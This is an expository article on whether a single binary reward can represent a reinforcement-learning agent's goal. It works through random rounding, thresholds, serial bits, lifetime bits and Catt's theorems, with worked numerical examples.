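# Can a single binary reward represent what a reinforcement-learning agent should achieve?

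## Rewards, goals and the ways of turning a reward into bits

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the consequences of its own actions. The agent acts, its environment returns an observation and a reward, and the agent acts again. The reward is a single number, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. In the standard set-up, the designer can specify what the agent should achieve only through the reward. Someone who wants a robot to carry cups without breaking them has to choose rewards that favor doing so.

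Often the reward can only be 0 or 1, as when a program wins or loses a game, or a checker accepts or rejects an answer. Engineers also create such signals on purpose by converting a finer reward into zeros and ones, which is usually called reward binarisation. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022), a doctoral thesis whose chapter on the subject is joint work with Joel Veness and Marcus Hutter, describes it as a common rule of thumb that can simplify a problem. Careless use can also change the problem or discard information the agent needed. Whether that happens depends on the kind of environment, how the bit is produced, and what one means by "representing" the original goal.

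### Agents, environments and value

At each time step *t*, the agent chooses an action *a*, then receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy π gives the probability of each next action for every possible history. The environment μ gives the probability of each next observation and reward for every history and action.

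Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, and the sum of the discounted rewards is the return. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99: a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86, and after 17 steps only 0.84, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. The value of a policy at a given history is the return one should expect from following it from there on:

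$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i \;\middle|\; h_{<t}\right]$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before step *t*, and the expectation is over the randomness in both the environment and the policy. An optimal policy is one with the highest value. Catt also allows weights other than powers of γ, and a final step after which rewards no longer count.

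Work on binarisation usually assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. This assumption loses little generality, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive factor does not change the optimal policies, and neither does adding a constant if the interaction never ends. If the interaction can end, adding a constant can change which policies are optimal. Suppose an agent in a maze receives a reward of -1 per step until it finds the exit. Adding 1 to every reward makes each step in the maze worth 0, so the agent has no incentive to leave quickly unless it continues to receive 1 per step forever after reaching the exit.

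Environments vary widely in how much of the past can affect what happens next. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) uses the running example of an online shop that shows a customer one advertisement after another and earns a profit when the customer checks out. If the customer's current state (the contents of the basket and the willingness to go on shopping) and the current advertisement determine the probabilities of what happens next, the shop faces a Markov decision process (MDP). Earlier events matter only through the current state. If the shop cannot see part of that state, such as the willingness to go on shopping, it faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) and has to infer the hidden part from what it has seen.

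Catt works in a more general setting than either. It has no state, and the next observation and reward may depend on the whole history, including past rewards. The shop would be such an environment if a supplier raised prices after every profitable day and the agent could tell only from its rewards.

A bandit, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", is much simpler. The agent chooses repeatedly among several arms whose payoffs it does not know. In the shop, this means showing each customer a single advertisement without knowing anything about the customer. Nothing the agent does changes the arms, so its only difficulty is to find the good ones without wasting too many pulls on the others. Regret is the reward the agent would have earned by always pulling the best arm, minus what it did earn, and theorists mostly study its expected value. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*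 (Russo, 2026) considers a bandit with two arms that succeed with probability 0.495 and 0.505. An agent that picks between them by tossing a fair coin has an expected regret of 0.005 per pull, or 5 successes per thousand pulls. In MDPs and other environments, regret is measured against an optimal policy.

### The reward hypothesis

The framework assumes that a stream of numbers can express a goal. The computer scientist Richard Sutton stated this assumption explicitly in 2004, claiming that everything people mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of as maximization" of the expected sum of a number that the agent receives. This claim is known as the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out the conditions under which it holds, and combines it with John McCarthy's description of intelligence as the computational part of the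 ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), are more wary of the hypothesis and list it among three dogmas that have shaped the field.

Sutton's wording requires a number but leaves open how fine-grained it must be. A real number can have infinitely many digits, while a bit has only two values, the fewest a signal needs to distinguish anything. Even if the hypothesis holds for numbers, a bit might be enough, or some goals might depend on the gradations between 0 and 1.

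Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob, and distinguish the task from the signal she uses to express it. Binarising a reward raises the narrower question of whether bits can replace a numerical reward that Alice has already written. Even a perfect replacement would reproduce any mistakes she made in choosing the numbers. If no numerical reward could express her task, the bits would fail to express it too.

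Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference over histories, or over lotteries between histories, that exists before anyone specifies an environment. The reward that expresses the goal may be something the agent can compute from its own observations, or it may be an extra signal from an outside observer. Binarising the reward loses more information when it comes from outside. An agent that can still read the full score off its screen loses no information when its separate reward channel is reduced to one bit.

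### Three ways to turn 0.6 into bits

Suppose the original reward at some step is 0.6.

Random rounding replaces it with the outcome of a biased coin, which gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. Catt defines the operation on the whole environment. For each observation *o*, the new probability of seeing *o* together with a 1 is

$$\bar{\mu}(o1 \mid ha) = \sum_{r} \mu(or \mid ha)\, r$$

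where *h* is the history, *a* the action, and the sum runs over the possible rewards. The same expression with 1 − *r* in place of *r* gives the probability of *o* together with a 0. The average reward stays at 0.6, though no single bit is anywhere near it. The price is noise. A constant reward of 0.6 shows itself fully at the first try, whereas the share of ones in a hundred coin tosses still typically misses 0.6 by up to 0.05. Random rounding also hides how the rewards were spread. An action that pays 0.2 or 1.0 with equal chance has the same average as a steady 0.6, and after rounding the two produce identical coins. Russo uses a reduction of this sort to carry results about success and failure over to general bounded rewards.

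Threshold binarisation replaces a reward with 1 if it reaches a fixed level and with 0 otherwise, so 0.6 becomes 1 under a threshold of 0.5 and 0 under a threshold of 0.75. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses both thresholds in an experiment where a model draws a box around an object in a photograph. The reward is the area shared by the model's box and the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover together. Under the 0.5 threshold, a box that scores 0.6 earns as much as a perfect box, because every reward on the same side of the threshold counts the same. Unlike a coin flip, this method adds no noise, but somebody has to choose the threshold, and that choice becomes part of the goal.

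Writing the reward in binary and sending its digits one at a time over several steps preserves more information about it. In binary, 0.6 is 0.100110011…, with the pattern 1001 repeating, so a four-digit scheme sends 1, 0, 0, 1, which represents a half plus a sixteenth, or 0.5625. Eight digits give about 0.598. Catt fixes the number of digits in advance and accepts that some rewards will be slightly off. The environment does not change while the digits arrive. The agent still chooses actions, as the format requires, but they have no effect until the last digit arrives, so one step of the original problem becomes four or eight. The agent also has to give the first digit more weight than the second, which an ordinary sum of rewards does not do by itself.

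### Four meanings of "represent"

Whether any of these schemes represents the original reward depends on how much of that reward must be preserved. For example, suppose three policies earn a constant 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 per step. With γ = 0.9, the discounted sum of a constant reward is ten times the per-step reward, so the policies have values of 3, 6 and 8.

The strictest reading requires every policy to keep its exact value at every history. In the example, random rounding meets this requirement because the expected values are still 3, 6 and 8, but a threshold of 0.5 changes them to 0, 10 and 10. Comparing values at every history also requires matching each old history with a new one in which the past rewards have become bits. Several old histories may match the same new one, and the policy's value would then have to be the same at all of those old histories.

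A looser reading requires only that binarisation preserve the ranking of policies, not their exact values. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) uses this reading, in which a reward function represents an ordering of policies if one can derive the ordering from it. Abel and colleagues likewise count an ordering of policies as one kind of task. Halving every reward would pass this test but fail the strictest one. The threshold of 0.5 fails even this test, because the policies with values of 6 and 8 now tie.

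A still looser requirement is that the optimal policies stay optimal. With a threshold of 0.75, the policies have values of 0, 0 and 10, so the best one stays optimal but the two weaker ones become tied. The requirement must also prevent inferior policies from becoming optimal, because otherwise a signal that is always 1 would satisfy it by making every policy optimal. Abel and colleagues include this condition when they treat a task as a set of acceptable policies. They also explain why someone might want more than this. In a small grid world with a goal square and a fire, "reach the goal as fast as possible" identifies the best behaviour but does not distinguish standing still from walking into the fire. That difference could matter a lot for an agent that never quite reaches the optimum.

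The weakest of the four readings concerns an agent that has to learn about an unknown environment, and it requires only that the agent end up acting well. Regret is the natural measure: the agent succeeds if its average regret per step shrinks towards zero, even if the bits changed values and rankings. Meeting the other three requirements does not guarantee this, because they compare policies in a fixed environment and do not address how an agent would find the good ones. The schemes that do best on the strict readings also do not always make learning quickest. Suppose the three policies above were the arms of a bandit. An agent that saw bits from a threshold of 0.75, and knew they were free of noise, would need to try each arm once. With random rounding, it would have to distinguish an arm that gives a 1 with probability 0.6 from one that does so with probability 0.8, and doing that reliably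 takes about forty pulls of each.

### The two jobs of a reward

The trouble with learning arises because a reward both defines the agent's goal, which is to maximise the sum of rewards, and is an observation the agent can learn from like any other. Abel and colleagues credit Sorg with a similar distinction between a reward's role in defining the task and its role as "bread crumbs" that lead the agent to a solution efficiently.

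The two roles are easy to see in a bandit, because the agent observes only rewards. Murphy describes an agent that faces arms paying 0 or 1 and holds a probability distribution over each arm's unknown success rate. If the agent initially treats all rates as equally likely, its estimate for each arm is one half. A single success raises that estimate to two thirds, and a single failure lowers it to one third. The agent's next choice depends on these estimates, and therefore on past rewards, even though it has already collected those rewards and cannot earn them again.

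Binarisation can preserve the goal but obscure information the agent needs to achieve it. In a game where the agent may open only one of two doors, the first reward might be 0.3 if the prize is behind the left door and 0.4 if it is behind the right. The difference of 0.1 adds little to the total reward, but the agent can use it to find the prize. A threshold of 0.5 removes this clue by turning both rewards into 0. Random rounding preserves only weak evidence, since it produces a 1 with probability 0.3 for the left door and 0.4 for the right. Serial bits preserve the clue because the binary forms of 0.3 and 0.4 differ in the third digit after the point.

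An agent that knows the rules of an MDP and can see its state doesn't need such clues, and its past rewards add nothing to what the state shows. Catt remarks that most theory also assumes policies that ignore past rewards, because this simplifies the analysis, although a policy meant to learn to perform well would naturally depend on them.

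## The case that one random bit is enough

Catt proves that if neither the environment nor the policy reacts to past rewards, replacing every reward with a random bit of the same expected value leaves the policy's value unchanged at every history. Under that condition, random bits represent the original rewards even on the strictest reading of "represent".

### Why random rounding keeps every value

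Take a machine with a single button. When the agent presses it, a green light comes on with probability 0.7 and the machine pays 0.8, or a red light comes on with probability 0.3 and the machine pays 0.1. The average payment is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. After random rounding, one press has four possible results, with these probabilities:

| | Bit is 1 | Bit is 0 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
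| Green light | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Red light | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.59 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

The proof uses only the totals. Each light comes on as often as before, and the probability of a reward of 1 equals the old average reward.

Both facts hold for any environment μ and its rounded version $\bar{\mu}$. Adding the probability of an observation *o* with a 1 to its probability with a 0 gives

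$$\bar{\mu}(o1 \mid ha) + \bar{\mu}(o0 \mid ha) = \sum_{r} \mu(or \mid ha)\,(r + 1 - r) = \mu(o \mid ha)$$

so rounding does not change how often the agent sees *o*. A bit's average is just its chance of being 1, which is

$$\sum_{o} \bar{\mu}(o1 \mid ha) = \sum_{o}\sum_{r} \mu(or \mid ha)\, r$$

and the right-hand side is the original expected reward.

The remaining step is to go from one press to a whole lifetime. In a reward-independent environment, the next observation and reward depend only on past actions and observations. If the policy also ignores rewards, the probability of any particular sequence of actions and observations is

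$$\prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi(a_i \mid a_1 o_1 \ldots a_{i-1} o_{i-1})\; \mu(o_i \mid a_1 o_1 \ldots a_{i-1} o_{i-1} a_i)$$

Past rewards appear nowhere in this product, so turning them into bits cannot change it. The agent therefore runs into the same situations equally often with and without rounding, and in each of them the average bit equals the average reward. It follows that the expected bit at step *t* equals the expected reward at step *t*, for every *t*. A value is a discounted sum of such expectations, so

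$$V^{\pi}_{\bar{\mu}}(\langle h \rangle) = V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h)$$

where ⟨*h*⟩ is the history *h* with its rewards turned into bits. Any rule for converting those past rewards will do, since neither the environment nor the policy looks at them.

Catt's proof works backwards from the final step, using a second definition of the rounded environment that seems to contain a mistake. That definition sets the probability of *o* with a 0 to one minus the probability of *o* with a 1. On the button machine, the two probabilities for the green light would then add up to 1, and so would the two for the red light, so all four would total 2. The definition also includes future values in the probability of a 1. If the agent presses the button forever with γ = 0.9, the definition gives a green light with a 1 a probability of about -1.03. When there is only one possible observation, the extra terms cancel and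 the definition agrees with random rounding. The theorem still holds, because the argument above needs only Catt's original definition.

It follows that a policy optimal for the bits is also optimal for the original rewards. The theorem covers only policies that ignore past rewards, but an agent that knows its environment cannot do better by using past rewards if the environment is reward-independent.

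The condition on the policy matters for policies that are not optimal. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.6 and another always gives 0.4, and the agent follows the rule "stay after a reward of at least 0.5, otherwise switch". With the original rewards, it settles on the better lever and averages 0.6 per step. With random bits, it has a 40% chance of leaving the better lever after each pull, and the same chance of staying on the worse one. In the long run it spends 60% of its time on the better lever and averages only 0.52 per step. Each lever's average reward is unchanged, but the rule reacts to individual rewards, which are now noisy.

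Every MDP qualifies, because the visible state contains all the relevant information from the past. Environments in which the last few observations serve as the state also qualify. Catt also lists all POMDPs, which seems too broad. A POMDP qualifies if its rewards provide no information about the hidden state beyond what the observations provide. In the game with two doors, the first reward gives a clue to the prize's location, so what the agent should expect next depends on an earlier reward. The theorem does not cover such games or environments that respond directly to past rewards.

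Even where the theorem applies, it concerns only average returns. With γ = 0.9, a constant reward of 0.6 gives a return of exactly 6. Randomly rounding each reward to 0 or 1 keeps the average return at 6 but adds a standard deviation of about 1.1. This spread comes from the rounding rather than the environment, and it makes no difference to an agent that maximises expected return. It would mislead an agent told to avoid risky returns, because a constant reward would appear risky.

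### Rewards outside the range from 0 to 1

No coin lands heads with probability 7 or -2, so a designer with such rewards has to rescale them first. If the lowest possible reward is *a* and the highest is *b*, the new reward is

$$r' = \frac{r - a}{b - a}$$

On a scale from -10 to 10, for example, a reward of 4 becomes 0.7. If the interaction never ends, every policy's value *V* becomes (*V* − *a*/(1 − γ))/(*b* − *a*), so the ranking of policies stays the same. The ranking also stays the same if all episodes have the same length, because the shift then changes every policy's value by the same amount.

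When episodes differ in length, the shift rewards the agent for prolonging them. In the maze of the previous section, this removed the reason to hurry. It can also reverse a preference. Suppose rewards run from -1 to 1 and γ = 0.9. The agent can take a reward of 1 that ends the episode, or accept -0.2 at every step forever. Ending the episode has a value of 1, and continuing has a value of -2. Rescaling the rewards to run from 0 to 1 turns them into 1 and 0.4, so ending the episode still has a value of 1, but continuing now has a value of 4.

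Rescaling changes the preference because an agent whose episode has ended still receives 0, while a 0 on the old scale corresponds to 0.5 on the new one. The designer can fix this by continuing to give a reward of 0.5 per step after the end, or a reward of 0 or 1 decided by a fair coin toss if rewards have to be bits. The quick exit is then worth 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 and the endless option is still worth 4, which restores the original preference. If the original rewards are never negative, the designer can more simply divide them by the largest reward, which leaves zero where it is.

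### Bits without chance

A designer can also use a deterministic binary reward if she only needs to preserve the optimal policies. Suppose an MDP has finitely many states and actions and never terminates, and she knows which actions are optimal in each state. She gives a reward of 1 for an optimal action and 0 for any other. An agent that always acts optimally receives 1 at every step, for a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is the maximum possible. A policy that has any chance of taking a suboptimal action in some state has a lower expected return from that state. The policies that are optimal from every state are therefore the same under the new reward as under the original.

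The drawback is that she has to solve the problem before she can write down the reward. Her table of bits might still help her train an agent that cannot solve the problem by itself, but nobody could use it to solve an unsolved problem.

The table also provides little information about suboptimal policies, and what it does imply can be badly wrong. For example, in a room with three actions, the best might earn 1 per step, a slightly clumsy one 0.99, and the third might lead into a fire, where every action earns 0 for ever. With γ = 0.9, always taking the clumsy action has a value of 9.9, and walking into the fire has a value of 0. Under the optimal-action bit, the clumsy agent has a value of 0, because it never takes the best action. The agent that walks into the fire has a value of 9, because it earns 0 once and then 1 at every step, since all actions in the fire are equally good.

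No choice of fixed bits can avoid this problem in general. An MDP with *S* states and *A* actions has only 2<sup>*SA*</sup> tables that assign a fixed bit to each pair of state and action, which is about a trillion for ten states and four actions. Numerical rewards can produce infinitely many orderings of policies once policies may randomise. For example, suppose there is one state with three actions, which earn 1, *x* and 0. If *x* is 0.6, the middle action beats a fifty-fifty mixture of the other two, and if *x* is 0.4, it loses to that mixture. Each value of *x* between 0 and 1 makes the middle action tie with a different mixture, so each gives a different ordering. There are only eight tables of fixed bits for the three actions, and none of them ranks all three strictly, because a fixed bit allows only two scores. A random bit can be 1 with probability *x*, which gives the middle action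 an expected reward of *x*.

Discounting can supply some of the missing gradations without any randomness. Brugnara, Valentini and Micheli (2025), in *Exploiting Symbolic Heuristics for the Synthesis of Domain-Specific Temporal Planning Guidance*, train a system to guide a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of events leading to some goal. To guide the search, the system should estimate how many events away the nearest goal is. One of their rewards, which they call binary, pays 1 on reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, except that a dead end costs -1. If the nearest goal is *d* events away, the optimal value is

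$$V^{*} = \gamma^{\,d-1}$$

since the single 1 arrives at the *d*-th step, after *d* − 1 rounds of discounting. With γ = 0.9, distances of 1, 2 and 3 have values of 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The values get smaller as the distance grows, so the best policy takes the shortest route, and one can read the distance off the value by taking a logarithm. Strictly speaking, this reward has three levels. Changing the -1 to 0 would make it a true bit, and dead ends would still have a lower value than every state from which the agent can reach a goal.

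Brugnara and colleagues also consider an undiscounted reward of -1 per step, which makes the value -*d*. They see an advantage in avoiding the logarithm, which is numerically unstable. At a distance of 100 with γ = 0.9, the discounted value is about 0.00003, and a small error in it would cause a large error in the estimated distance.

The two rewards agree on the shortest route in the planning problems, where every event has a definite result. They can disagree when chance affects how long a route takes. Suppose one route always takes ten steps, while another is equally likely to take one step or nineteen. An agent that receives −1 per step is indifferent between them, because both take ten steps on average. With the discounted bit, the steady route has a value of 0.39 and the uncertain one 0.58, so the agent chooses the uncertain route. A designer who wants to minimise the average number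 of steps would need a reward other than the discounted bit.

### One bit for a whole lifetime

So far the agent has received a bit at every step, even if most of them were 0. It can make do with one bit in its entire life. After each step, a coin decides whether the agent's life ends, which happens with probability 1 − γ. If life goes on, the agent receives nothing. If it ends, a second coin turns the reward *r* of that last step into a verdict: success with probability *r*, and failure otherwise. The chance that life ends at step *i* is γ<sup>*i*−1</sup>(1 − γ), so

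$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-1}(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[r_i] = (1-\gamma)\,V$$

An agent that maximises its chance of success also maximises the expected return, because all values shrink by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

If γ = 0.9 and an agent must choose between "1 now, then 0.4 forever" and "0 now, then 0.5 forever", the returns are 1 + 3.6 = 4.6 and 0 + 4.5 = 4.5. With the lifetime bit, an agent that picks the first option has a 10% chance of dying right away, in which case it certainly succeeds, and a 90% chance of living on and then succeeding with probability 0.4. Its total probability of success is 0.1 + 0.36 = 0.46, compared with 0 + 0.45 = 0.45 for the second option. The first option is slightly better under both measures.

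The example also shows that the chance of dying is part of the goal. With γ = 0.95, an early death is half as likely, and the chances of success become 0.43 and 0.475, so the agent should now wait. The two options tie when γ is about 0.909.

The chance of stopping is the same at every step, so surviving for a while does not change the agent's preferences. At any history, the remaining chance of success is 1 − γ times the remaining return. Other ways of weighting the future need only a different schedule of stopping probabilities. If four steps count equally and nothing counts after them, life should end with probability 1/4 after the first step, 1/3 after the second, 1/2 after the third, and 1 after the fourth. Each step then has an overall chance of 1/4 of being the last.

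The idea is much older than the work on binarisation. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley gave his stochastic games a chance of stopping at every move. *Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games* (2010) describes the version in which a payoff occurs only where the game stops and the chance of stopping can differ from state to state. Random stopping is also useful when the rewards remain numbers. In one construction from *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023), the agent leaves a first phase with a fixed probability at each step and keeps every reward it has collected until then, not just the last. Its expected total in that phase is therefore the ordinary discounted return, with no factor of 1 − γ.

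Zwick and Paterson (1996) turned numerical payoffs into pure wins and losses in order to compare how hard different games are to solve. In their discounted games, two players move a token along the arrows of a network. Each arrow carries a number, and one player wants the discounted sum of these numbers to be large while the other wants it to be small. The games they translate them into have no numbers to collect, only a winning square and a losing square. After rescaling the numbers to lie between 0 and 1, they send the token along an arrow with number *w* only with probability λ, their discount factor. With probability (1 − λ)*w* it goes to the winning square instead, and otherwise it goes to the losing one. If $x_j$ is the value of the position at the far end of the arrow, the value of choosing that arrow is

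$$(1-\lambda)\,w + \lambda\, x_j$$

in both games, provided one multiplies the discounted sum by 1 − λ. One player always chooses the arrow for which this is largest, the other the arrow for which it is smallest. The resulting equations are the same for both games and have only one solution, so the values must be equal.

In these discounted games, a move always leads where the player intends. Gurvich and Miltersen (2008), in *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games*, extended the construction to moves with random results. This covers MDPs, which are games where only one player has choices. (Their printed construction appears to swap the probabilities of stopping and continuing, an easily corrected error.) They also translated in the opposite direction and concluded that games with rewards along the way are no harder to solve than games with only a win at the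 end, up to a polynomial factor in computing time. This is very strong support for the single bit, but it applies to players who already know the rules and only need to work out how to play.

Zwick and Paterson needed only fair coins for this. Their games can use any rational probability, and they show how to build each one from coin tosses. To get 0.6, for example, one can toss a fair coin three times, which has eight equally likely results. Three of these count as 1, two count as 0, and the other three mean tossing again. The ratio of 1s to 0s is then 3 to 2, so 1 has probability 0.6. The number of tosses grows in proportion to the number of digits in the probability's binary form.

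Even a goal without discounting can fit into a lifetime bit, if the lifetime is long enough. Some designers care about the average reward per step in the long run, so that no finite stretch at the beginning matters. Zwick and Paterson show that, for a game with *n* positions and whole-number rewards between -*W* and *W*, one can recover the exact long-run average from the discounted game with

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{4n^{3}W}$$

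A game with ten positions and rewards of -1, 0 and 1 requires λ = 0.99975, or an average lifetime of 4,000 steps. If the game includes random moves, the guarantee requires much longer lifetimes. Gurvich and Miltersen's bound for finding an optimal strategy is an average lifetime of 131,072 steps even for a game with two states whose rewards and probabilities are fractions with no numerator or denominator above 2. An agent that gets one bit per lifetime would wait that long, on average, for each bit. This is a worst-case bound, and most games of that size would presumably need much less.

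### Utility as a probability of success

The lifetime bit closely resembles an idea from the theory of rational choice. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to measure a person's preferences with gambles. The person chooses between getting a certain outcome for sure and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome under consideration with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. The value of *p* at which the person has no preference between the two is the utility of the sure outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. Health economists still use this method, called the standard gamble, to ask how large a risk of death a patient would accept for a cure.

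On this scale, a utility of 0.6 means "as good as a 60% chance of the best outcome". The lifetime bit is the outcome of such a gamble. When the agent's life ends at a step with a reward of 0.6, the agent gets a 60% chance of success instead of the reward, which is equally good by the definition of utility.

The exchange assumes independence, meaning that replacing one possible result of a lottery with something equally good leaves the whole lottery equally good. People often violate independence in experiments, for example by paying extra for certainty. Someone who stands by such preferences on reflection has a reason to reject the random bit. They would have the same reason to reject expected return as the measure of a policy, so the objection is not specific to binarisation.

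Erio Castagnoli and Marco LiCalzi (1996), and later Robert Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), described utility as a probability in another way, with no best outcome to win. They imagine a decision maker who only wants to meet a target but is unsure what the target is. If *X* is the uncertain outcome, *T* the uncertain target, and the two are independent, then

$$\mathbb{E}[u(X)] = P(X \geq T)$$

where *u*(*x*) is the probability that the target is no higher than *x*. A manager who thinks that head office may demand any profit between 0 and 10 million, all equally likely, should give a profit of 6 million a utility of 0.6. The argument also runs in reverse. Any bounded utility function that rises with the outcome has, after rescaling and some care at jumps, the form of a probability distribution over targets, so maximising expected utility is the same as maximising the chance of hitting a suitable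 target.

Random rounding is the simplest case. It draws a threshold uniformly between 0 and 1 and outputs a 1 if the reward *r* reaches it. The output is therefore 1 with probability *r*, as with the biased coin. If the threshold were drawn from a different distribution, the agent would maximise a distorted version of the reward.

The probability that the bit is 1 can represent a utility that need not be a sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over whole histories, and a single random bit given at the end of an episode can express any bounded utility over those histories. Suppose a designer wants a robot to deliver either parcel A or parcel B, but not both. She could set the probability of a 1 to 1 if the robot delivers exactly one parcel, 0.3 if it delivers neither, and 0 if it delivers both. Whoever assigns the bit must have watched the whole episode, which the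 step-by-step version does not require.

In all of these schemes, the agent doesn't need the number, but the reward must still be 1 with the right probability. Usually the designer has to write down 0.6 and then toss a weighted coin. Sometimes the environment supplies the randomness. In the online shop, each customer who sees an advertisement either buys or doesn't. If every sale earns the same profit, the shop can give its agent a reward of 1 per sale without knowing that the true rate is 0.6.

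### Faithful binary rewards

Russo recently used a single verdict of success or failure in studying success conditioning, a way of improving policies. It involves collecting a batch of attempts made with the current policy, keeping the successful ones, and training a new policy to imitate the actions in them. Developers of language models do this when they fine-tune a model on its own successful answers. The method requires knowing which attempts succeeded, but many tasks give only a score.

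Russo's solution is to scale the total score *Y* of each attempt to lie between 0 and 1, then label the attempt a success with probability *Y*. The label is drawn once and stays fixed. He calls such labels faithful because the average label equals the average score under every policy, so raising the success rate and raising the expected score are the same goal. If *Y* is 1 − γ times the discounted return, the label is as likely to be 1 as the lifetime bit would be on the same sequence of rewards. However, Russo's label is based on the whole score of a finished attempt, while the lifetime bit is based on one reward and requires cutting the attempt short.

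With faithful labels, one can work out exactly what success conditioning does. Let π₀(*a* | *s*) be the old probability of action *a* in state *s*, *Q*(*s*, *a*) the chance of success after taking it, and *V*(*s*) the overall chance of success from that state. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

$$\pi_{+}(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

Conditioning a policy on success scales each action's probability in proportion to its expected score. Suppose a policy chooses equally often between two actions with expected scores of 0.4 and 0.8, for an average of 0.6. After conditioning on success, it chooses them with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, and the average rises to about 0.67.

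That is a relative gain of one ninth. Russo proves that the relative gain at any state is at least the variance of *Q* across the old policy's actions divided by the square of the mean of *Q*. In this example, that bound is (0.2/0.6)², also one ninth. Since the bound is never negative, the new policy is never worse than the old one, although the gain is tiny if all actions score about the same. Russo's proof was for tasks that end in success or failure, but the same proof works for any bounded score if the labels are faithful.

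A single label can still mislead. An attempt with a score of 0.1 counts as a success one time in ten, and the new policy then imitates it along with the good attempts. These errors average out in Russo's results, nearly all of which describe exact conditioning and ignore the effects of limited data. With real data, it would take roughly 20,000 lifetimes of each to distinguish the 0.46 from the 0.45 in the earlier example with any confidence.

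## The case that one bit is too little when past rewards carry information

Random rounding preserves every policy's value as long as the future does not depend on past rewards. When it does, the guarantee fails. Catt proves that no other way of turning each reward into a single bit can restore it, because some environments have no binary version that gives every policy the right value at every history.

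### Three histories and two bits

The proof uses an environment in which the agent sees only its rewards and its actions have no effect. The first reward is 0, 1/2 or 1, and it determines the probabilities of all later rewards, each of which is 0 or 1.

| First reward | Chance that each later reward is 1 | Value after the first step | The same with γ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1/(1 − γ) | 10 |
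| 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 of that | 6.67 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 of that | 3.33 |

Binarisation replaces the first reward in the history with a bit. Since there are three possible rewards and a bit has only two values, at least two of the three histories become identical. An environment with binary rewards can give this merged history only one value, but the original histories had different values, so the merged value is wrong for at least one of them. Changing the probabilities of the later rewards does not help, because the theorem already covers every binary environment.

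The theorem assumes a fixed rule for converting past rewards into bits. A random rule does no better, although Catt does not discuss this case. Under random rounding, a first reward of 1/2 sometimes becomes 0 and sometimes 1, so its history sometimes looks the same as one that began with a reward of 0 and sometimes the same as one that began with a reward of 1.

The difficulty is the merging, since coin tosses can easily produce each of the three values separately. Just before the theorem, Catt makes a much broader claim in a lemma, that for any assignment of values between 0 and 1 to histories, some binary environment has exactly those values. This cannot be right as stated. With γ = 0.9, an agent that is certain to have a value of 1 at the next step must have a value of at least 0.9 now, not 0.1. The theorem does not depend on the lemma.

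Catt points out that the theorem rules out only an exact match, and that bits might still come close. In the example they do not come very close, because the best compromise for two merged histories is the midpoint of their values, which misses both by at least a sixth of the maximum, or 1.67 on a scale of 10.

A variation makes the error larger. Any fixed rule gives the same bit to at least two of the three rewards. Suppose every later reward is 1 after one of these two and 0 after the other. With γ = 0.9, the values are 10 and 0, so any single value assigned to both is off by at least 5 for one of them. Across environments in general, the error can therefore be half of the whole range of values.

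### A game with three buttons

Binarisation does not harm the agent in Catt's example, because the agent's actions have no effect. All policies therefore have the same value and are optimal both before and after binarisation. An agent that sees only a bit would predict its future rewards less accurately, but it could not act any worse. The theorem rules out the strictest reading of "represent", but it does not show that binarisation ever leads to worse behaviour.

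Catt's chapter has no example in which it does, but a small change produces one. Suppose a machine first gives a reward of 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does, and the agent observes nothing else. The agent then presses one of three buttons and the game ends. The left button gives a reward of 1 if the first reward was 0, the middle button if it was 1/2, and the right button if it was 1. A wrong button gives 0.

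An agent that sees the first reward always wins, and an agent that sees nothing wins a third of the time. With a threshold of 0.5, a first reward of 0 becomes 0, and the other two become 1. A bit of 0, which comes up a third of the time, identifies the left button for certain. A bit of 1 leaves two equally likely buttons. The probability of winning is

$$\frac{1}{3}\cdot 1 + \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

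With random rounding, the bit is 1 with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, depending on the reward, which averages to 1/2. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the reward was 1, given a bit of 1, is

$$\frac{\frac{1}{3}\cdot 1}{\frac{1}{2}} = \frac{2}{3}$$

so the agent should press the right button. A bit of 0 points to the left button with the same probability, and the agent again wins two thirds of the time. It never presses the middle button, so it always wins after a reward of 0 or 1 and always loses after a reward of 1/2.

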